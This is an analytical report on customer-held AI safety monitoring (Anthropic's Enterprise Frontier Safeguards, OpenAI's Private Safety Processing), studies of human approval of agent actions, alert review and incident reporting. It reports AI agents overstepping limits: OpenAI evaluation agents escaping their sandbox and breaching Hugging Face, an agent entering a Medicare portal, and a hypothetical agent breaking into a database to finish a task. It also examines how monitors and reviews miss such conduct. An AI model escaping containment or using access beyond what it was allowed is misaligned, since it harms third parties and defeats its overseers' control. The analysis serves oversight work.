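On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models instead of following Anthropic's rule. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it was already testing with some customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented PSP as a rival answer to the same problem. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations.

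In the standard version, the customer sets up storage on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions there for patterns that would not be visible in any single request. These include people repeatedly probing the model's safeguards or coordinating across accounts, and agents continuing after someone tells them to stop.

When the software flags activity, it sends the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI only the activity's category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't open the content, even after a flag, but OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and it may choose to show OpenAI the relevant material if it wants to appeal or explain that the activity was legitimate.

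OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. By late November OpenAI was offering what seems to be this version under the name "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". People at OpenAI are not allowed to read the stored content unless the law requires it. For at least some of its APIs, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. A sample is enough to show how customers generally use a model, but it could easily miss some steps of an attack spread over many requests.

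The customer may not get to choose between the two versions. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models and move them to Private Retention, with prior written notice. Its documentation requires suspicion of severe risk only for Safety Retention, a stricter arrangement under which OpenAI's staff can read flagged content. A bank that chose ZDR because no prompt may leave its own cloud should therefore ask what would happen if OpenAI withdrew it.

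OpenAI had promised to begin the roll-out and publish a technical white paper in September. Its November documentation refers customers to a white paper and a set-up guide. It also requires customers who use their own storage to meet additional technical and operational conditions.

### How Anthropic's system came about

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its own system for keeping monitoring records with the customer. One of the groups it consulted was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members worked with Anthropic on the design for months. According to the centre's president, Scott DePasquale, they worked out who would hold the data and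 the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look at the data.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement as a retreat. Anthropic did retreat on who holds the records, but somebody must still keep them for 30 days. Anthropic calls the result zero data retention because it retains nothing itself. For the bank, the change replaces a system in which nobody had to keep records with one in which the bank must keep them.

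EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. For almost three months, these customers could use the models without the stored records that Anthropic considered necessary for effective detection. The announcement doesn't mention any substitute for those records.

The public beta opened to eligible organisations only on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried the system privately. Anthropic intends it for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold the data. The standard 30-day rule still applies to other commercial customers.

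### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the bank's programmers use Fable through Anthropic's API, in a workspace that the bank has set up for EFS. The bank supplies the storage (Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage), the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit logs. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and move the data. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the company expects these fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage.

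When a programmer's agent sends a request, Claude answers as usual, and Anthropic's real-time safety checks still apply. The system then writes an encrypted copy of the prompt and response to the bank's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. Anthropic's *Features overview* calls the encrypted copies "Sealed Safety Data". Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that these copies can also include the model's reasoning, which a customer might otherwise see only in summary.

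The bank holds the keys to these files, but Exame reports that Anthropic stores the data in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Sealed Safety Data therefore doesn't replace the bank's own logs, and the bank may store the same session twice, once for Anthropic's software and once for its own investigators.

Automated systems then search a rolling window of the stored traffic, so they examine only what has already happened. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* gives the example of an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes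 or covers 15 minutes of traffic.

Who runs the scan depends on how the bank accesses the model. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and the data never leave its environment. On the Claude Platform and Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data, so it presumably runs the scan too. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider may read the content on any of these routes. The beta doesn't yet support Microsoft's Azure service.

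The bank may be able to check when the software reads its records. Anthropic says that each operation it performs with a key under its general feature for customer-managed keys appears in the customer's cloud audit logs. If the keys for EFS work the same way, an auditor at the bank could see when the software had used them, but not what it had concluded.

If the scan finds something, the system creates a Safety Case. This is an alert file, not the written argument for a system's safety that engineers also call a safety case. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that it contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The bank can fetch the file from its cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the software where its security team already collects alerts from other systems.

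The security team must then review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. None of Abdullahi, Help Net Security or Exame explains how the team gets from an identifier to readable text. If the team has to find the session in the bank's own logs, those logs need to contain the same identifiers. A bank that joins the beta should test this before its first real alert.

Abdullahi reports that the team has seven calendar days to respond. Anthropic's announcement and its feature list don't mention a deadline, so the figure rests on his report. Seven days would be reasonable for an investigation that involves interviewing a programmer but far too long to leave a stolen access key in use, so the bank should cancel the key before investigating.

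Anthropic also gets an alert, according to Metz, but can't see the related data. Abdullahi describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata. What reaches Anthropic from Bedrock and the Google-managed version is less clear, because Help Net Security says the entire data flow there stays with the cloud provider. If that includes alerts, Anthropic would have to rely on AWS or Google to tell it about misuse of its most capable models.

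### What has changed hands

The two systems differ most in what they allow the developer to do with an alert.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | PSP with the customer's storage | PSP with OpenAI's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Customer's cloud account, customer's keys | Infrastructure the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, customer's keys |
| Detection | Automated scan of stored traffic; the cloud provider runs it on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | OpenAI's automated systems, across related requests | The same systems, on flagged content and a sample of requests for at least some APIs |
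| Human review | Customer's staff only | Customer's staff; OpenAI sees what the customer chooses to share | The same, unless the law requires OpenAI to read the content |
| Signal to the developer | An alert with metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Enforcement | Customer responds first, within seven days according to Abdullahi; Anthropic's usage policy still applies | OpenAI may act on the signal; the customer can appeal | The same |

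Both versions of PSP keep OpenAI's existing exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse.

Customers now hold the records, have people read the flagged ones, and make the first response, all of which Anthropic intended to do itself under its June rule. The developers still design the detectors, and so decide what counts as suspicious, and they can still cut off access. Wells Fargo describes the division accurately in Anthropic's announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

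EFS allows better monitoring than ordinary ZDR, under which Anthropic kept only its classifiers' results and flagged sessions. With EFS, every covered request leaves a record, and software examines the records together. Anthropic could in principle have the software search the past month's traffic for a newly discovered attack.

Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have opened a flagged transcript and decided for themselves what had happened, which they can't do under EFS. Whether EFS is an improvement depends on what customers would have done without it. If most would have eventually accepted the June rule, Anthropic gave up useful evidence to keep them happy. If they would have switched to a competitor that offered ZDR, Anthropic gained monitoring it wouldn't otherwise have had. OpenAI's promise in August made switching more likely.

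### The case for customer-held records

The bank's staff can read records that Anthropic's reviewers perhaps should not. A compliance officer with clearance for unannounced takeovers can open the agent's session without exposing confidential information to someone not cleared to see it. Banks already monitor employees for dishonesty, so they also have trained people, procedures and lawyers for this kind of work.

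Reviewers at the bank also know things the text doesn't show, such as whether the bank ordered a test of its payment server that week. If it did, they can close a case about a programmer's search for weaknesses in a few minutes, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to write to the bank and wait for an answer. If it didn't, the bank can remove the programmer's access the same day.

Spreading the records out also has a security benefit. Under the June rule, a thief who broke into Anthropic's storage might have found a month of source code and legal advice from thousands of companies. With EFS, the thief would have to break into each company's cloud separately. Some companies will protect their storage worse than Anthropic would, but each breach would expose fewer records.

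Another practical argument is that companies in regulated industries might otherwise be unable to use these models at all. One executive quoted in Anthropic's announcement says the safeguards allow his firm to use AI in parts of the business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose which customers and partners to quote, and several of them helped design the system. Their statements are good evidence of what large companies wanted, but they don't show that the monitoring works.

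### The case against

Anthropic can't check whether the bank's answer is right. Suppose customers review 100 Safety Cases and report that 90 were false alarms. The scan may be flagging too much harmless work, or reviewers may be closing cases without reading them carefully. Anthropic would see the same 90 answers either way, so if it made the scan less sensitive in response, it might remove correct alerts.

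Anthropic can't use the transcripts to improve the scan either, because Help Net Security reports that nobody may use the data to train models or classifiers. This protects customers' secrets, and most customers would probably have insisted on it. But it means a real attack at one bank can't be used as a training example to help protect another. Anthropic has to rely on staged attacks, traffic from customers without EFS, and whatever a customer volunteers.

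The loss is greatest when the model is at fault. Suppose the bank's agent breaks into an internal database because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Anthropic might learn from the Safety Case that an agent gained unauthorised access, but not which instruction the agent misread, what it wrote in its reasoning beforehand, or which tool output prompted it to try. Anthropic's engineers would want those details to reproduce the fault and retrain the model, but the records are in the bank's storage, which Anthropic can't read.

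Anthropic learns something from the alerts alone. If cases of unauthorised access rose at fifty customers in the week after a new version came out, the pattern would be hard to miss, and Anthropic could ask those customers for examples. But a rare fault that produces ten alerts a month, all in a broad category with many false alarms, could easily go unnoticed.

The bank may also have a reason to give a misleading answer, because an honest one might mean admitting that its security was poor, that an employee committed a crime, or that its managers had approved something the usage policy forbids. Under both systems the developer knows that there was an alert, so the bank can't deny that, but it can still call the alert a false alarm.

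OpenAI faces a related difficulty when it decides whether to act, because it knows only the category and severity of the activity. Suspending the account may cut off a bank that was testing its own servers, but waiting may leave an attacker with access. The customer can resolve the uncertainty by sharing the transcript, though a misbehaving customer is the least likely to do so.

It is also unclear how well customer-held scans can detect an attack spread across several customers' accounts. Anthropic illustrates the need for EFS with an operation, described in its September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the attackers worked through one customer's account, a scan of that customer's records could have connected the steps, but if they had used twenty customers' accounts, somebody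 would have had to compare the results of twenty scans. Anthropic could try to make such comparisons using metadata, but neither its announcement nor the reports on the beta mention this.

### What the systems don't cover

On the Claude Platform, EFS covers requests to the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface for sending prompts to a model, in a workspace configured for EFS. It excludes code-execution containers, uploaded files, the results of batch processing and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. It also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the American law on health data. These exclusions may change because EFS is still in beta. The bank needs to check which of its projects are excluded before it assumes that EFS monitors all its use of Claude.

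The detectors look only for serious misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions, which is a small part of what a usage policy forbids. If the bank's credit tool marked down applicants from one district, the scan would probably not create a Safety Case, because nothing in the text would resemble a cyberattack or a stolen password. The bank would still have to find the pattern by comparing decisions.

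Alerts about the credit tool might not reach the bank anyway, because the application builder has the Anthropic account and so would hold the records and receive the Safety Cases. Some of the firms quoted in Anthropic's announcement are such builders, and they present it as an advantage that their customers' data stay with them. Anthropic says it is working to support products that other companies sell to eligible customers, but doesn't specify whether the bank or the builder would then get the alert. The builder can't interview the bank's loan officers and may not know which of them used the tool.

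A bank that uses both Claude and GPT would also have two separate monitoring systems, and if an attack were split between the two models, each system would cover only half of it. To connect the halves, the bank would need its own readable logs of both models.

### Private Inference

With both EFS and PSP, the developer's or cloud host's computers handle readable text only while the model processes the request. OpenAI is also trying to close this gap. Metz reports that in November it was testing a system it calls private inference, which was at the alpha stage, before beta. The system would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the company's technology was processing them.

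Metz doesn't describe how it works. One established method is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted from the people who operate the machine and can prove to the customer which software it is running. Safety checks could still run inside such a system because its software can read text that OpenAI's staff can't. But OpenAI would have to decide beforehand exactly what those checks may report. If a check raised an unexpected alarm, nobody at OpenAI could look at the traffic to find out why, and OpenAI would have only the customer's account of what happened.

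Private inference would remove a bank's remaining need to trust OpenAI's staff and internal controls with its secrets. It would also make OpenAI even more dependent on the bank for evidence of how its models behave.

### Missing figures

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reports by Metz, Abdullahi, Help Net Security and Exame state what share of attacks the scans detect or how many of their alerts are false. OpenAI's August post gives no such figures for PSP. These accounts rely mainly on the companies and their customers, and none describes an outside test of either system.

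A bank can't plan its staffing without an estimate of how many false alarms it will get. If its programmers run 100,000 sessions a month and the scan wrongly flags one in 10,000, the security team gets about ten unnecessary cases. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the team gets about a hundred, each with a seven-day deadline if Abdullahi is right. The detection rate matters just as much, because a month without Safety Cases could mean that nothing went wrong or that the scan missed something. The bank could test this by having its security staff stage a few harmless attacks, if Anthropic agrees, and counting how many produce an alert.

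None of the descriptions of EFS explains what happens if the customer doesn't respond to a Safety Case. Since each case has a status, Anthropic can probably tell which ones are still open. It might send a reminder or suspend the account. If it does neither, a customer that ignores every Safety Case could keep using the model on the same terms as one that investigates them all.

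## Having the customer's own staff review and oversee

Contracts, the AI Act and the developers' monitoring systems all rely on people at the bank, but for two different tasks. One is to approve or correct a model's actions as they happen. A programmer allows or refuses a command proposed by the coding agent, and a loan officer accepts or changes the credit tool's recommendation. The other is to investigate alerts afterwards. A member of the security team opens a flagged session, perhaps because of a Safety Case, and works out what happened.

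People often call both approving an agent's actions and investigating them afterwards "human oversight" or "review", so the two are easily confused. A programmer who approves a command has a few seconds and sees little beyond the next step, but he can prevent the harm. An investigator may have days, the full record and a chance to interview the programmer, but by then the agent has already deleted the table. Approvals can also mislead investigators. If a loan officer accepts a bad recommendation, nobody gets an alert, and an investigator who later sees her approval may assume the recommendation was sound.

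### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents can ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this kind of review. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six testers refused a command that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

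Anthropic had a commercial interest in these figures, which it published to justify making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have worried less about damage than the bank's programmers would. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and any check can catch most attacks if it blocks enough ordinary work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

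According to Anthropic, people in everyday use approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention when an agent asks about something they can judge, such as how it plans to do the job. The bank might therefore get better decisions from its programmers by asking them fewer questions.

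Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, so the survey doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it gives the bank little reason to expect that a talk about past incidents would solve the problem.

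Showing people more information does help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had said that the auditor should get only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier. In the study, each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

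| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

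Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas a programmer at the bank may see hundreds of safe requests in a row and so have less reason to be suspicious.

Standing rules could spare people some of these decisions, but only if the rules allow or forbid actions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most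 decisions until the agent was already working. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The share of excessive actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action separately. The bank's security department should therefore probably set the "never" rules itself, instead of leaving each programmer to choose.

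### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined how closely people choose to supervise agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

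Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users would notice harm. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them.

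On the API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex ones. A Claude model made these estimates. Anthropic's staff checked some by hand and found that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figures are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in the traffic. They leave out any later review in customers' own systems and cover single tool calls, not whole tasks.

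Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, but should ask whether somebody can monitor the agent and intervene. The company benefits when customers interrupt its agents less, but the experiments on approval support its doubts about blanket approval. But being able to intervene helps little when an agent can delete a database table in a second. For actions like that, the bank needs a technical block or a person who reviews them carefully before approving them.

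### Correcting recommendations

Loan officers face a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and used a high error rate, so the result doesn't predict how often radiologists go wrong at work, but it does show that expertise reduces the bias without removing it.

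Explanations may not stop staff from being misled by a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the system showed them a visual explanation.

In one experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. In the Commission's own account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

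These professionals rejected the advice almost half the time, but they didn't reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice. A bank therefore can't prove that its review works by showing that officers often overrule the credit tool. It still has to compare many decisions to find out whether the tool discriminates.

Some evidence points the other way. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply copied a chatbot's assessments. They couldn't reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show what doctors would do with wrong advice. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous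 cases. That may well be right, and it is a good reason to keep loan officers, but it doesn't mean they will find the tool's mistakes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), Ben Green argued that people overseeing algorithms can't reliably prevent the harms they are expected to prevent. He also argued that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security, and lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results. Green was writing about governments, but a similar thing could happen with the credit tool. The developer can cite the policy that requires human review, the application builder its contract, and the bank can blame the loan officer, even though the officer had only four minutes to review the file.

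Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed testing whether human oversight works and not relying on it where it fails. The bank could run such a test cheaply by putting 50 applications with deliberately wrong recommendations among the officers' files, preventing the resulting decisions from taking effect, and counting how many errors the officers correct. If they correct only ten, the bank has to improve the tool or change the review, because the officers' approval isn't providing much protection.

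### How many alerts the investigators get

Suppose a large company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month, and ten of these are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, roughly half of one employee's working month.

A large company can afford this review. Keeping the reviewer attentive is harder, because only one alert in 112 is real. After a few weeks of reading harmless sessions, she may start closing alerts as automatically as a programmer approves commands.

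| Situation | True alarms a month | False alarms a month | Review time at five minutes each | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9 | 1,000 | 84 hours | 1 in 112 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 84 hours | 1 in 102 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 9 hours | 1 in 12 |
| Small firm with 10,000 sessions, original detector | 0.09 | 10 | 50 minutes | 1 in 112 |

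The reviewer's workload depends mostly on the number of false alarms, because harmful sessions are so rare that catching more of them hardly changes it. One way to reduce false alarms is to have a language model check each alert before a person does. If the model dismissed 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones, the reviewer would get about 100 false alarms and eight real ones. Each month, the company would miss roughly one real case but save 75 hours of work, and the reviewer might do better on the remaining alerts.

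The small firm, by contrast, needs less than an hour a month for review, but it gets a true alarm only about once every 11 months, so its reviewer has probably never seen a real case. Reviewing alerts is also unlikely to be her main job, and she may even be the engineer who set up the agent.

### Judging a flagged session

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a harmful session when she reads it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar task. Twelve employees of a large technology company read the records of finished agent tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They took just under four minutes on average and were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

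The researchers then tried a better interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the relevant steps. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy rose only to 77%, and in so small a study that rise could be due to chance. When they accepted an incorrect answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. In the researchers' earlier tests, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer at the bank could make the same mistake with an agent that explained each step sensibly but opened a customer file it didn't need.

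*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide. In the study, 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When faulty code passed the visible tests, the programmers fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers with stronger Python skills did better, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The bank should therefore choose reviewers who understand the work the agent does, not simply those who use agents most.

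The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. These times include having the agent write the code as well as reviewing it, but they suggest that five minutes per alert is optimistic. At 11 minutes each, the 1,009 alerts would take 185 hours, too many for one full-time employee.

A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is worrying for someone who sees more than a hundred false alarms for each real one.

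*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 73 people who use agents, and they considered the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice. This is their opinion and not a measurement, but it makes sense, since people usually notice a crashed program sooner than a leaked file.

### Whom the reviewer is judging

A reviewer at the bank may recognise what happened and still have reasons not to record it. Suppose an alert shows that a programmer had the agent copy customer records to his own computer. The reviewer may have worked with him for years and believe his explanation that he was testing a backup. If she reports him and is wrong, she has damaged a colleague's career over an automated alert, whereas if she wrongly believes him, perhaps nobody will ever find out.

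The case might instead concern a profitable product. If an investigator finds that the credit tool marks down applicants from one district, the bank may have to stop using it, and the manager who loses the income may have a say in her promotion. She can avoid this without lying by asking for more data, calling the pattern inconclusive or leaving the case open until the next version of the tool.

The bank employee who reviews alerts has the hardest job when the harmful use is the bank's own policy, because an ordinary security team looks for people who break the company's rules. If senior managers decide to use an agent to monitor staff in a way that the developer forbids, every session will match the agent's instructions. The reviewer may close the alerts as authorised use, which is accurate as far as the bank is concerned.

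Reviewers may also have to judge their own decisions. The engineer who gave the agent access to the live database is often the person who best understands an alert about it, and the cause may be that he gave the agent too much access. He could blame the model instead, and the developer would then look for a fault that doesn't exist.

Moving the review to the developer wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. An Anthropic employee who reviewed the same session would be judging her employer's model and a paying customer, though she wouldn't know the programmer and her bonus wouldn't depend on the bank's loans.

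### What banks and hospitals already do

Banks could reply that they have handled such conflicts for decades. They have staff who investigate colleagues for fraud, teams who review alerts about possible money laundering, and specialists who check the credit models that other departments build. Many hospitals have doctors review one another's cases after an unexpected death. These institutions know how to handle confidential records and how to question a colleague without assuming guilt. A bank that adds AI alerts to this work would have far more relevant experience than a software firm that has never investigated anyone.

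The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models in banking sets a useful standard by calling for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. For example, a security analyst who understands a credit tool but can't make anyone stop using it lacks the necessary influence.

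Having such departments isn't enough, though. Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' consent or under false pretences. The bank had auditors and internal investigators throughout. Those investigators were dealing with a practice that brought in the sales managers wanted, and an investigator of a profitable AI product would be in the same position.

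To be independent, the bank's AI reviewers should report to somebody who doesn't run the product, such as the head of risk or a board committee. No reviewer should handle an alert about their own work or a close colleague's, and reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on how much the product earns. Cases about the bank's own policies should go to people who can question senior management, probably the board or an outside lawyer.

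The customer's reviewers also need enough authority to act on what they find. They must be able to read the full logs, interview staff and suspend an agent's access without waiting for the business department to agree. They should also be able to send findings to the developer without the product manager's permission, although the legal department may have to remove confidential details first. The manager can appeal a suspension, but the agent should stay off until the appeal is decided.

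The bank should also check the reviewers' work. Planting staged cases among the alerts would reveal more than rereading a random selection of closed ones. If reviewers had wrongly closed four of the nine real cases in the example, a random check of 50 closed alerts would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. Airports use staged cases to test X-ray screeners, whose displays sometimes show an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. With 20 staged cases a month, the bank would learn how many its reviewers recognise, for less than two hours of extra work. The reviewers would also see a real or staged harmful session about once in every 35 alerts instead of once in 112, which may help them stay attentive.

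A small firm can't set up a separate department for one real case a year. It could hire an outside company to review its alerts, whose staff wouldn't be judging colleagues and would have seen real cases at other clients. But the outside company would read confidential sessions, and many customers objected to review by the developer because they didn't want outsiders reading them. It would also depend on the firm for its fees, so the contract should let it report serious findings to the owners or the board, not only to the manager who hired it.

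## Reporting incidents back to the developer

A reviewer at the bank who finds that a model has done something harmful can suspend the agent or the tool, but she has to rely on the developer to retrain the model, and the developer can do that only if somebody tells it what happened. Her report may have to go through the bank's lawyers and an application builder before it reaches the developer, and EU law may require a report to an authority as well.

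### How long OpenAI took to learn about its own agents

Two incidents from 2026 provide a baseline because OpenAI operated the agents involved in them itself, so it didn't depend on a customer to report what the agents had done.

In July, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, unaware of its own part in it. OpenAI found out on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline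 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

The other intrusion happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear of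 the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | After 9 days | Within 55 days |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | After 9 or 10 days, depending on the account | After 84 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its records, which nobody had examined in time. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything, so the case supports keeping old records where somebody can search them. In July, the organisation that suffered the consequences noticed first, which supports relying on deployers. Both cases involved internal agents, in one case without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a similar fault in a released model, where it would probably have less information.

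OpenAI also took about four weeks to report the Medicare intrusion after documenting it. It later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A bank's legal department could easily make the same mistake of waiting until its investigation is complete.

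### Preserving the evidence

Suppose that on a Monday in March 2028, a reviewer at the bank confirms that the credit tool marks down applicants from one district, many of whom belong to an ethnic minority. The tool first went on sale that January, so the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to it.

Her most urgent task is to preserve the evidence. Routine deletion could remove it from the developer's logs within weeks and from the bank's within months. She has to suspend deletion at the bank and ask the builder to do the same for its prompts and responses. The builder should pass the request on to the developer or cloud host. If the builder uses zero data retention, its own copy may be the only one.

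She should also record which versions of the tool and the model were running, because either could change within the week.

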